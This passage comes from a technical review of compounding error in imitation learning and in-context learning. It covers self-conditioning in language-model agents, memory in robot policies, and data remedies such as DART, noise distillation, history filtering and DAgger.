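Regret depends on how much probability moves and between which arms. Moving 20 points of probability from an arm with an expected reward of 0.70 to one with 0.69 lowers expected reward by 0.002 per step, or 1 unit over 500 steps. The same movement from an arm with an expected reward of 0.9 to one with 0.1 lowers it by 80 units over 500 steps. A posterior sampler is most undecided between arms that look about equally good, and errors there add little regret. This is probably why GDPT's regret in the normally distributed bandit closely followed that of Thompson sampling over 500 steps, even though its action probabilities remained measurably different.

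## What drift looks like in robot policies and language-model agents

The bandit and grid-world models of the previous section acted on their own histories for hundreds or thousands of steps without an obvious decline, but language models and robots often get worse as a run goes on. A long run can end badly without compounding, because independent errors also accumulate. At an error rate of 4.5 per cent per step, half of all 15-step runs contain at least one error. Researchers have recently begun to edit models' histories to test whether early mistakes make later performance worse.

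### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a long task made of easy steps. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user supplied one word, and the model added the word's value to a running total and replied with only the new total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. On separate tests of looking up and adding numbers, the models were almost perfect.

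All but the smallest of the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models almost always got the first turn right. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. A constant error rate could explain that drop, so Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy. A turn counts as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically count again later. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

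This decline could have come from the length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. If the model does worse than at turn 1 even when the history has no errors, the length must be responsible. Raising the share of errors doesn't change the length, so any further decline must come from the errors.

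Length and earlier errors both turned out to reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. But even these models got worse as the share of errors in their history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is good evidence for the pessimists' central claim that mistakes in a model's input cause more mistakes.

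### Decline without mistakes

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a rising error rate can have other causes. The task is a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model writes how many records it has processed so far, copies the record's code and adds two numbers. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Serval ran Qwen3-8B on 20 such ledgers, leaving the model's real answers in its history, and scored each part of the task separately.

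The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for processing the current record stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 per cent per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly declined. The chance of a run's first error in recognising duplicates was 0.19 per cent per step up to step 200 and 1.1 per cent per step afterwards. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

Some of the rise comes from the design of the test, since a record can't repeat one from 300 steps ago until step 300. For repeats of records 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

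To test whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Serval recounted using only steps with no earlier errors of any kind in the run. The rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and a repeat on a second machine gave almost the same figures. Five errors is a small number, and Serval treats the result as exploratory, but it suggests that a model can get worse over a long run before it has any mistakes to condition on.

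In another experiment, Serval set the counter in one of the model's answers 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would score every later count as right, because each adds 1 to the last, even though every one is wrong for the task. One mistake thus had a lasting effect without making the next mistake more likely, which is how loss accumulates in the quadratic bound.

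(The running sum fails where the counter holds, but the counter only needs to go up by 1. Serval's instructions also told the model to keep a running count, so continuing from the last value was a reasonable way to follow them.)

### What a history of mistakes predicts

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning occurs because the model produces the likeliest continuation of its input, and a list with many errors is likely to continue with more. Added difficulty doesn't explain the effect, because a wrong total doesn't make the next addition harder.

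A model trained by algorithm distillation (AD) imitates one known source, whereas a language model learns from text by many people and is then trained further in ways that aren't all imitation. Because there is no single source algorithm to compare the language model with, nobody can calculate the distribution ratio in Lin and colleagues' theorem or the model's error rate relative to a source. The optimistic theorems therefore yield no definite prediction about language models.

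Ortega and colleagues' account can still apply if the hidden variable is the author's reliability. Someone who has got ten sums wrong will probably get the eleventh wrong, so a model predicting someone else's text is right to treat past mistakes as evidence of more to come. If it makes the same inference from its own answers, it becomes less accurate and makes further mistakes it could have avoided.

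The same misreading could have the opposite effect on an AD model. In its training data, clumsy actions were followed by slightly better ones, so a run of mistakes might set the model back without starting a decline. The model would also see the rewards its mistakes earned, whereas the user in the running-sum task never says whether a total is right. These are reasons not to assume that Sinha and colleagues' result holds for AD. Their method would still be easy to apply, by inserting bad pulls into the model's history and comparing its next choice with the source algorithm's.

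*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tests more directly whether models treat their own answers as evidence. Armstrong asked 22 models a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differ only in that one token, which contains no information about chess because the model didn't choose it, yet it shifted the second answer. Removing one direction from the model's activations eliminated at least 83 per cent of the shift in every model.

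Armstrong's main experiment prompted the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. A real respondent's first answer is evidence of what that person thinks, so a convincing imitation should stay consistent with it. Although the shift looks like self-delusion, it is an error only if the model is supposed to be reporting facts about chess.

A model that is only copying its history can also look overconfident. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a history containing a failed software command and its error message. The average probability they assigned to that command, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

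In Swamy and colleagues' causal bandit, too, a failure made the learner more confident in the arm that had failed. But that happens only if the feedback is unreliable enough for the learner to discount it, and the error messages in Gumaan's experiment were always true. Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83 per cent of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text because it was in their context, and we can explain that without supposing that they inferred anything about an informed expert. Within each model family the larger model copied less, but Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

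### Remedies at run time

Thinking before answering worked best in the running-sum task. Some Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before each answer, and the chat software then deletes that reasoning from the history. With this mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text, or that deleting the reasoning may have made each turn more independent.

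They also found that the reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. The models can do without those answers in this task because the history still contains all the user's words, unchanged by the models' mistakes. If the models were adding up the words afresh, they were doing roughly what Ortega and colleagues recommend, using their observations as evidence and ignoring their own past actions.

Step-by-step prompting alone didn't stop Gemma3 models from getting worse when Sinha and colleagues filled the models' histories with faulty working. Prompting models to recheck their last total before each turn, called self-verification, helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

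Another remedy is to shorten the history. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and it performed better the fewer turns they kept. But their task was a running sum, which is ideal for trimming because the model needs only the last total and the new word. If the last total is wrong, trimming preserves the mistake. In a bandit task, old payoffs are the evidence for which arm is best, so trimming them would discard what the learner had learned.

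Trimming is also a common proposal for agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. After a failed attempt, the agent can start again with that attempt deleted from its history. Yang (2026) argues for this in *Why Retrying Fails*, using data from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. If attempts were independent, 98.6 per cent of the tasks should be solved within three tries, but 81.2 per cent were. Yang's model fits this gap if a failed attempt left in the history makes errors 7.1 times as frequent at each step.

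However, the gap may have another explanation. If some bugs are much harder than others, a first failure suggests the bug is hard, and a fresh start won't make it easier.

Gumaan found that deleting a failed command from the agent's context multiplied exact repeats of that command by 2.6 without changing task success. Deletion restores the input that produced the command, so a model that always picks its most likely output will produce the same command again. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) likewise reports that fresh context changed how agents failed without making them succeed more often.

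Replacing the model's own words with a true statement of the situation looks more promising. Gumaan replaced the failed command with a short description of what had gone wrong, which removed 76 per cent of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands didn't reduce repetition.

Serval tried something similar in a harder version of the ledger, with irrelevant text before every record. The counter failed within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when each message also stated the last correct count, whereas 19 runs had errors when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. Serval's own program supplied the correct count, and an agent on a real task would need a similar source. This would be easy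 to provide for a bandit learner, which would need only a count and a total for each arm.

### Agents on longer tasks

Realistic work has many acceptable next steps, so planting a known mistake in it is harder. Sinha and colleagues instead went through annotated records of failed agent runs and judged how many resembled self-conditioning. They estimated 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). The categories they counted are broad, and include plans that are too long or illogical because of earlier errors. An agent that simply can't do the task might produce similar records.

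Mistakes are common enough to cause trouble. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a judge model found errors in 79 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96 per cent on another, and that the agent had limited ability to recover from them.

Drift in these settings can be abrupt. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. They resemble the failure of the bandit model that repeats its slip, and averaging over runs would make them look like a gradual decline.

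Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far an agent's histories drift from those it was trained on. Their case is closer than the others to AD because they fine-tuned the student agents on recorded runs of one known expert, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 software-repair tasks at random and collected 50 runs each from the expert, a student with 7 billion parameters and a student with 32 billion.

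At each turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, arranged so that similar histories get similar numbers. Lauffer and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution to groups of ten histories and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert. In its usual squared form this is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big),$$

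where $\mu$ is the mean of each group and $\Sigma$ its covariance. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Between groups of the expert's own runs it stayed very low, so chance variation doesn't explain the rise.

The measurement confirms that a cloned agent's histories become less and less like its training data, but it doesn't show that errors compound. With every turn, even a cloned agent with a constant error rate becomes more likely to have left the expert's path, so all three views predict a growing distance for an imperfect clone. The distance also doesn't distinguish mistakes from harmless differences in style, such as reading files in another order. Late turns may exaggerate the distance because they include only unfinished runs, and an agent that is stuck takes longer to finish.

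Some of the agents did get stuck. In the runs where a similar 32-billion-parameter student never submitted a fix, a judge model classed 58 per cent as caught in a loop. Those runs made up about 12 per cent of all the student's failures. Testing whether distance from the expert's history harms the student would require giving it the expert's history and its own at the same turn, then comparing the quality of its next step.

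### Robots with longer memories

Robot policies usually take in only the current camera images or a very short history. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with longer histories on tasks that require memory. In one, a two-armed robot has to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that may already contain some, then press a button. They trained diffusion policies on 200 or 250 human demonstrations per task, with these success rates:

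| Task | Current images only | With regular past images | With images of key events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in a drawer | 11.1% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Swap two mugs | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle (share completed) | 6.5% | 21% | 56% |

Adding regular past images hurt performance in two tasks and improved it in two. The evidence of harm is weak, since the drawer test had 18 trials and its 11.1 per cent success rate is two successes. The robot's behaviour in the marshmallow task is more informative. The policy with a history sometimes tried to empty its gripper when there was nothing in it, as if scooping had guaranteed a full load.

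That resembles a learner treating its own action as evidence, but the policy also received current camera images that could show the empty gripper. It could have learned a better rule, so this is closer to the causal confusion of the car and its brake light. Sobol Mark and colleagues see such spurious correlations as a symptom of poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and a few hundred demonstrations contain very few of them.

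Their best evidence comes from a simulated robot that types a seven-digit password. They trained the image-processing part of the network to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which the policy needs to know. This improved its predictions on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs, the accuracy of those predictions fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the share of correct digits fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The extra training had apparently taught the network cues that worked only on expert histories.

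In the mug task, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with regular past images worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the policy that used key events. This is evidence against self-delusion as the main cause there, because more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't cure it. The result fits the other two views, since good coverage should help under both.

Selecting key events can give better coverage from the same demonstrations. A separate vision model picks out moments such as marshmallows dropping into the bowl, and the policy receives only those images and the current ones. Two runs with different failed scoops then look alike to the policy. As in Gumaan's experiment, a short record of events worked better than a full record of the agent's actions. *Workspace Models* (2026), which also studies robot memory, mentions both the copying of past actions and the amount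 of data that long histories require.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, think the dangers of long histories have been overstated. They trained close to 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with three amounts of data for each task. With the smallest amount, longer histories hurt performance in three tasks but not in the two that involved only gripping and moving an object. With more data, the harm shrank or disappeared. The network design also mattered. An architecture from earlier work did badly even with plenty of data, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

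Agarwal and colleagues got high success rates on a real robot in their own version of the marshmallow task, using 100 demonstrations and 92 consecutive past frames. Sobol Mark and colleagues had used 250 demonstrations and four past frames spread over 12 seconds, but on a different robot, so we can't tell from the two results what made the difference. Agarwal and colleagues also did only one training run for each result, and their simulation figures are somewhat optimistic because they report the best of several saved versions.

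Their most useful test separates memory from skill. A robot pushes a block from one of two starting places to the centre, moves away, and then must push it back to where it started. With only 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to complete the pushing, but when they completed it, they usually returned the block to the right place. The policies used the history correctly but struggled with the movement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that misreading the history was the main problem.

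In another task, with 50 demonstrations and a different architecture, longer histories lowered the prediction error on new expert data but also lowered the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting followed by covariate shift. When data was scarce, training on a mixture of short and long histories restored most of the lost success rate. They add that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

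Short histories could also cause drift. When the robot had to grip the block instead of pushing it, a policy given only four frames couldn't distinguish the way out from the way back. It kept switching between the two, and the jittery movements took the arm into positions that weren't in the demonstrations, where it collided with things and missed its grasp.

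## Whether noisier or broader recorded data can cover the learner's histories

UCB never pulls the wrong arm at step 3, so a model can't learn from its records what to do after such a pull. One remedy is to deliberately make the records noisier until they include the kinds of history the learner will produce. The trainer can then collect all the data in advance, without running a partly trained model.

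Researchers have added noise to recorded data to force an expert to show how to recover from mistakes. They have also used noise to make a fixed policy look as if it were learning, which saves them from running a real learning algorithm on thousands of tasks.

### Perturbing the expert while it acts

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to an expert's demonstrations to record how the expert recovers from errors. It disturbs each command before the robot carries it out, so the expert has to correct the result at the next step. The training target in each recorded situation is the action the expert intended, not the disturbed command, so the learner gets examples of mistakes without learning to make them.

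The same could be done with UCB. Suppose the trainer swaps UCB's pull for the other arm 2 per cent of the time but keeps UCB's own choice as the target. Of 10,000 records in which A succeeds at step 1 and B fails at step 2, B is then pulled at step 3 in about 200, and it fails again in about 140 of those. UCB chooses A at step 4 in all 140. The rule "repeat the pull from step 3" fitted the original records perfectly at step 4, but it gets these 140 wrong.

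The noise should resemble the errors of the final policy, which doesn't exist until the data has been collected. Laskey and colleagues get round this by working in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations with some initial noise and train a policy on them.
2. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded situations, and give the noise the same covariance.
3. Scale the noise to a guess at the final policy's total error.
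4. Collect more demonstrations with the new noise and retrain on everything.

For continuous actions, step 2 sets

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi^*$ the expert and $x_t$ the state. For discrete actions, the noise rate is simply how often the two disagree. *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) shows what this does in practice. The robot was worse at predicting the horizontal position of its grasp than the vertical one, so the fitted noise was larger horizontally.

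Laskey and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. It matched DAgger, which trains on the learner's own states, in all four, while plain behaviour cloning fell short in two. On the hardest, a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies whose reward was 80 per cent lower than the expert's. Noise also narrowed the gap between a policy's error on the expert's states and its error on its own, which is direct evidence that recorded recoveries reduce covariate shift.

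Performance depended heavily on the amount of noise. Noise of a fixed size in every direction did badly and led to unsafe behaviour. Randomly oriented noise did about as well as the fitted kind if its overall size was right, but much worse if it was too large or too small. When four people taught a real robot to reach a bottle in a cluttered cupboard, the robot succeeded 49 per cent of the time without noise, 79 per cent with moderate noise and 72 per cent with twice that amount. Laskey and colleagues suspect that people found the higher level too hard to work with. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) also identifies DART's assumption about how well the disturbed demonstrator performs as a key limitation.

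Laskey and colleagues' theory is less informative than their experiments. It bounds the shift by $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the learner's runs and the recorded ones. $D$ is infinite when the expert is deterministic and the learner is imperfect, and Gaussian noise makes it finite. But the shift can't exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 2. They also note that noise brings no benefit if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, which agrees with the optimists' case for plain imitation.

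The experiments support using noise to produce examples of recovery. But these policies take only the current state as input, so the experiments don't test noise on a learner whose past mistakes stay in its input.

### Manufacturing a learning history

Algorithm distillation (AD) needs records of a source getting better. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, produce such records from a policy that doesn't learn:

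1. Take a policy that can already do the task and set $\varepsilon = 1$.
2. At each step, take a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the policy's action otherwise.
3. Save the state, the action actually taken and the reward.
4. Lower $\varepsilon$ slightly and repeat, so that the history begins with random behaviour and ends with the policy at its best. The last 10 per cent of the steps have no noise.
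5. Do this for many tasks and train a transformer on the result exactly as in AD.

This procedure differs from DART in step 3, where the random action is itself the training target. The model therefore learns to act randomly in the early part of a history.

| Method | Action in the history | Action the model learns to predict | Amount of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Disturbed | The expert's intended action | Matched to the learner's error |
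| Noise distillation | Random or the policy's | The same action | Falls over the history |
| DPT with random histories | Random | The best action | Total throughout |

Zisman and colleagues tested the method in Dark Room, a task with a hidden key and door, and Watermaze, using goals that were not in the training data. In the two grid tasks, the policy was a program that had access to the goal locations. The trained models improved over their own episodes in all three environments. In the grid tasks, they did about as well as ordinary AD and far better than expert distillation, which trains on expert behaviour alone.

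They also stopped the fall in $\varepsilon$ early, so that the demonstrators never became good. The in-context learner still beat the best behaviour in its data, with a return of 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in the key task and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze. Behaviour cloning failed on the new goals. An exact copy of the noisy demonstrator would only have equalled it, so the learner must have dropped some of the noise. One possible reason is that the demonstrator's intended action is still the most common one in each state, so a model that favours likely actions will outperform the demonstrator.

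Noise can vary what a demonstrator does, but it seldom produces a long sequence of correct steps that the demonstrator doesn't complete itself. In the key task, a demonstrator held to 15 per cent of the best possible return rarely reached the door, and the model trained on its records learned only to find the key.

The comparison with expert distillation can't establish whether policies learn recovery from noise, because expert records contain neither mistakes nor improvement and noise distillation adds both. In a more informative experiment, Zisman and colleagues reduced the noise over periods ranging from 200 to 10,000 episodes. The rate of decline was inversely proportional to the length of the period, so the overall share of random actions should have stayed about the same. Performance was best at 2,000 episodes. They suggest that faster schedules show too little exploration and that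 slower ones make the improvement hard to detect.

The second half of that explanation is doubtful. The model's context in this task was 160 steps, and at the pace that worked best, $\varepsilon$ fell by $7\times10^{-6}$ per step, or about 0.1 percentage points over the whole context. If the training segments were consecutive steps, each one showed practically no improvement.

A different explanation fits these numbers, but nobody has tested it. From a segment, the model can infer both where the goal is and how noisy the demonstrator was at that stage. On a new task, its first actions look random, so it continues to act randomly and thereby explores. Once it has reached the goal a few times, its history looks like that of a less noisy demonstrator, and it acts less randomly. Language models in the running-sum task got worse because they predicted more mistakes after seeing their own. Here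 the same inference would mostly help, although several mistakes in a row could return the model to random behaviour.

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, the predecessor of *Vintix II*, extend the method to continuous actions. Their demonstrator carries out a weighted mixture,

$$a_t = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,\pi_D(s_t) + \varepsilon_t u_t,$$

where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy and $u_t$ is drawn uniformly from the allowed range. A steady decline in $\varepsilon$ often made performance jump abruptly from random to expert, so they had to tune the schedule for some tasks. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 87 tasks in four domains. Starting from an empty context, it improved over successive episodes to nearly the demonstrators' level on the training tasks, and it coped with changes in gravity and viscosity. It couldn't yet handle substantially new tasks.

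The mixture has a side effect that the discrete version lacks. Polubarov and colleagues train the model to minimise squared error, so its ideal prediction is the average of the recorded actions. If the range is −1 to 1, the demonstrator's own action is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, that average is 0.4. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 0, whatever the demonstrator's action. A model that outputs its prediction would therefore begin with small actions, while the early training histories contain actions scattered over the whole range. In this respect the noise makes the learner's histories *less* like its training data. The model's progress on the training tasks suggests that the mismatch did limited harm there, but it may hurt performance on tasks that require real exploration.

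### How many histories there are to cover

Random data has to cover a very large number of possible histories. In a bandit with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, each pull adds one of ten arm-and-reward pairs to the history, so there are $10^{10}$ possible histories after ten pulls and $10^{100}$ after a hundred. No dataset will contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

That count exaggerates the difficulty, because many histories call for the same decision. If only the number of pulls and successes on each arm matters, the number of distinct cases for two arms after $t$ pulls is

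$$\binom{t+3}{3},$$

which is 286 after ten pulls, compared with about a million ordered histories. After a hundred it is 176,851, compared with $1.6\times10^{60}$. A network that learned to ignore order would have far less to cover. Chen, Du and colleagues found that trained DPT models don't ignore it completely, so the effective number lies somewhere in between.

Even by this more lenient measure, uniform random play covers the wrong cases, because it almost never produces the lopsided histories of a learner that has settled on one arm. With two arms, only about one in $8\times10^{21}$ random 100-pull histories has a split of 95 to 5 or more uneven.

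The distribution ratio, which measures how much likelier histories are under the algorithm to be imitated than under the one that collected the data, expresses the same problem. Lin and colleagues tested its effect in a bandit with five arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and 200 pulls. They trained DPT models and varied only the histories, of which a share $\alpha$ came from Thompson sampling and the rest from uniform play:

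| Share from Thompson sampling | Upper limit on the distribution ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential in the number of pulls |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The limit is $1/\alpha$ at any horizon, because any history that Thompson sampling can produce is at least $\alpha$ times as likely in the mixture as under Thompson sampling alone. If Thompson sampling supplies a tenth of the data, then in theory the penalty is at most a factor of ten, where it would otherwise be very large.

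Regret rose as the ratio increased. But even the model trained only on uniform play kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls, much better than the theory predicts. This is probably because early histories are still mixed enough to resemble random ones, and because the network generalises some way beyond them. The model then fell behind as its histories became more lopsided. This pattern supports the coverage explanation, but we can't tell from the regret curves alone whether the model makes more mistakes because of its earlier ones or just does worse on any long, uneven history. Lin and colleagues also report that in early experiments their models generalised poorly to runs longer than those in training.

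Mixing whole histories is quite different from adding noise to every action. Suppose the trainer disturbs UCB's pulls 2 per cent of the time, as in the DART-style example. The probability of recording an undisturbed UCB history is then multiplied by 0.98 at every step, and the ratio is

$$\mathcal{R} = 0.98^{-T},$$

or 7.5 at 100 steps and about 590 million at 1,000. Leaving half of the histories undisturbed would cap it at 2. The ratio counts the noise as a pure cost, because it concerns histories that the *source* would produce, whereas DART adds noise to cover the histories of an imperfect learner. Mixing clean and disturbed histories covers both.

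Lin and colleagues recommend adding histories from the expert algorithm, or from one that resembles it. This works well when the trainer knows how the finished model should behave. In a bandit problem, Thompson sampling takes a few lines of code and produces histories close to those of a good DPT model. There is usually no such program for a robot or a language-model agent.

### Throwing away bad histories

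Instead of adding noise, some researchers remove it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, score each recorded history by

$$U = \underbrace{\frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}}}_{\text{improvement}} + \lambda\underbrace{\left(1+\frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}}\right)}_{\text{stability}}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average return per episode, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are the history's best and worst returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the best return available in the task. $\bar R_D$ is the average size of the drops from one episode to the next, written as a negative number. For each task, the chance of keeping a history on each pass rises linearly with its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The passes repeat until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so high-scoring histories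 appear several times.

In four Dark Room-type tasks, filtering raised average returns by 8.8 per cent for AD and 11.9 per cent for DPT. When 30 per cent of the histories came from agents acting at random, the gains were 27.8 per cent for AD and 12.4 per cent for DPT. AD's larger gain makes sense, because AD copies the random agents and DPT doesn't. Each result comes from three training runs.

For compounding error, the stability term is a worry. Consider three histories of five episodes in a task with a maximum return of 20, with $\lambda = 1$ as in the main experiments:

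| Returns | Improvement | Stability | Score | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 | 100% |
| 0, 10, 20, 5, 20 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 1.025 | 3% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The middle history is the only one that shows a collapse followed by a full recovery, and the filter treats it as hardly better than a history in which the source learned nothing. A model trained on the filtered data would have few examples of what to do when things go wrong after a good start.

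The reported gains show that the benefits outweighed this loss in the tasks Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried, where the models did act on their own histories. But average returns can't show whether recovery itself suffered. A better test would put a bad episode in the context and compare models trained with and without the filter. Relying almost entirely on stability ($\lambda = 1{,}000$) also worked less well than balancing the two terms. For tasks that change over time, Run and Ding argue that a filter should keep the transitions that reveal when old context has stopped being valid. Those are likely to be the transitions where returns fall.

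Reweighting individual actions avoids some of this. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, leave the histories as they are and multiply the loss on each recorded action by

$$w = \exp(\hat A/\eta),$$

where $\hat A$ is an estimate of how much better the action was than the recorded policy's average behaviour in that situation. With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. A mistake thus remains in the input to later decisions but has little weight as something to copy, and a good correction after it has a lot. That is close to what DART achieves with an expert on hand.

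On bandits, the resulting model matched standard algorithms and did slightly worse than DPT, which was given the best arm as its target. In Dark Room, it started below AD and DPT but soon overtook them. Dong and colleagues made sure the Dark Room data included optimal actions by mixing an optimal policy with a random one. They think a model is highly unlikely to infer near-optimal actions from purely random data with no information about good policies. Reweighting changes which recorded actions the model copies, but it can't add recoveries that are missing from the data.

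### Mistakes that don't look random

Independent noise produces mostly isolated slips, so the recorded data will almost never contain the long runs of one repeated slip that latching produces. With a 2 per cent noise rate and two arms, the chance that a record contains ten wrong pulls in a row from a given step is $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$. A learner that latches will produce that history every time it slips at that step.

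Adding noise may be enough even if the data contains no histories of repeated mistakes. If the model learns from isolated mistakes in the data to correct itself at once, it won't make a second mistake in a row. DART relies on this when it concentrates its examples close to the expert's usual path. Noise is not enough if the model still repeats some of its mistakes, because each repetition takes it further from anything in the data.

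The trainer could choose noise that resembles the mistake. If each wrong pull had a 90 per cent chance of being repeated, ten in a row would appear in about 0.8 per cent of records. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) used a similar kind of noise called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action whatever the player chooses. The models read a few expert demonstrations of an unfamiliar game and then played it. Those trained on data from games with this kind of randomness did better on new tasks than those trained on data from deterministic games. The models also beat a lookup table that copied the demonstrated action for each state, so they could cope with at least some situations that the demonstrations didn't contain. Raparthy and colleagues weren't trying to cure latching,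 and the benefit could equally well have come from more varied states.

Learners' errors also depend on the situation, but DART uses the same noise distribution in every state. It fits that distribution to the policy's errors on the expert's disturbed runs. If a model is accurate almost everywhere but always makes the same mistake on one rare pattern of rewards, its average error will be low, so DART will add little noise and few of the records will show that mistake. Errors that arise only on histories the learner produces won't affect the fit.

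Adding noise helps even less with self-delusion. Replacing some of the expert's pulls with random ones weakens the evidence the pulls provide. But in the five-armed causal bandit with a 10 per cent expert error rate and 20 per cent false feedback, the formula for latching implies that failures begin to outweigh that evidence only when more than about 76 per cent of the pulls are random. A noise level matched to small execution errors would be far too low. With 76 per cent random pulls, the trainer might as well use DPT's fully random histories, which avoid the problem.

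## Whether the learner must be trained on histories it produced

When a trainer can't predict the learner's mistakes, the learner's own histories can supply them. A partly trained model acts in many tasks, an expert names the right action at each step, and the model trains on its own histories with those answers as targets. The three accounts of the mismatch differ on why this might help. If errors compound because the model reaches unfamiliar histories, training on those histories makes them familiar. If the model mistakes its own actions for evidence, it needs examples of histories in which the actions didn't come from a well-informed source. If close imitation of whole histories is enough, the learner's own histories can save data but aren't essential.

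### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the model for most later methods. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) and *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) both set out its steps:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. In round $i$, run a mixture of the two. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner does.
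3. Ask the expert what it would do in every situation that came up, and use its answers as targets, whoever acted at the time.
4. Add the new examples to those from all earlier rounds and retrain on everything.
5. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In a common version, $\beta_i$ is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

For the bandit model that repeats its slip, training on its own histories would add examples of slips, which its source's records lack. A thousand 100-step runs by the model would contain about 4,700 histories that end in such a wrong pull, and the source would label each with the paying arm.

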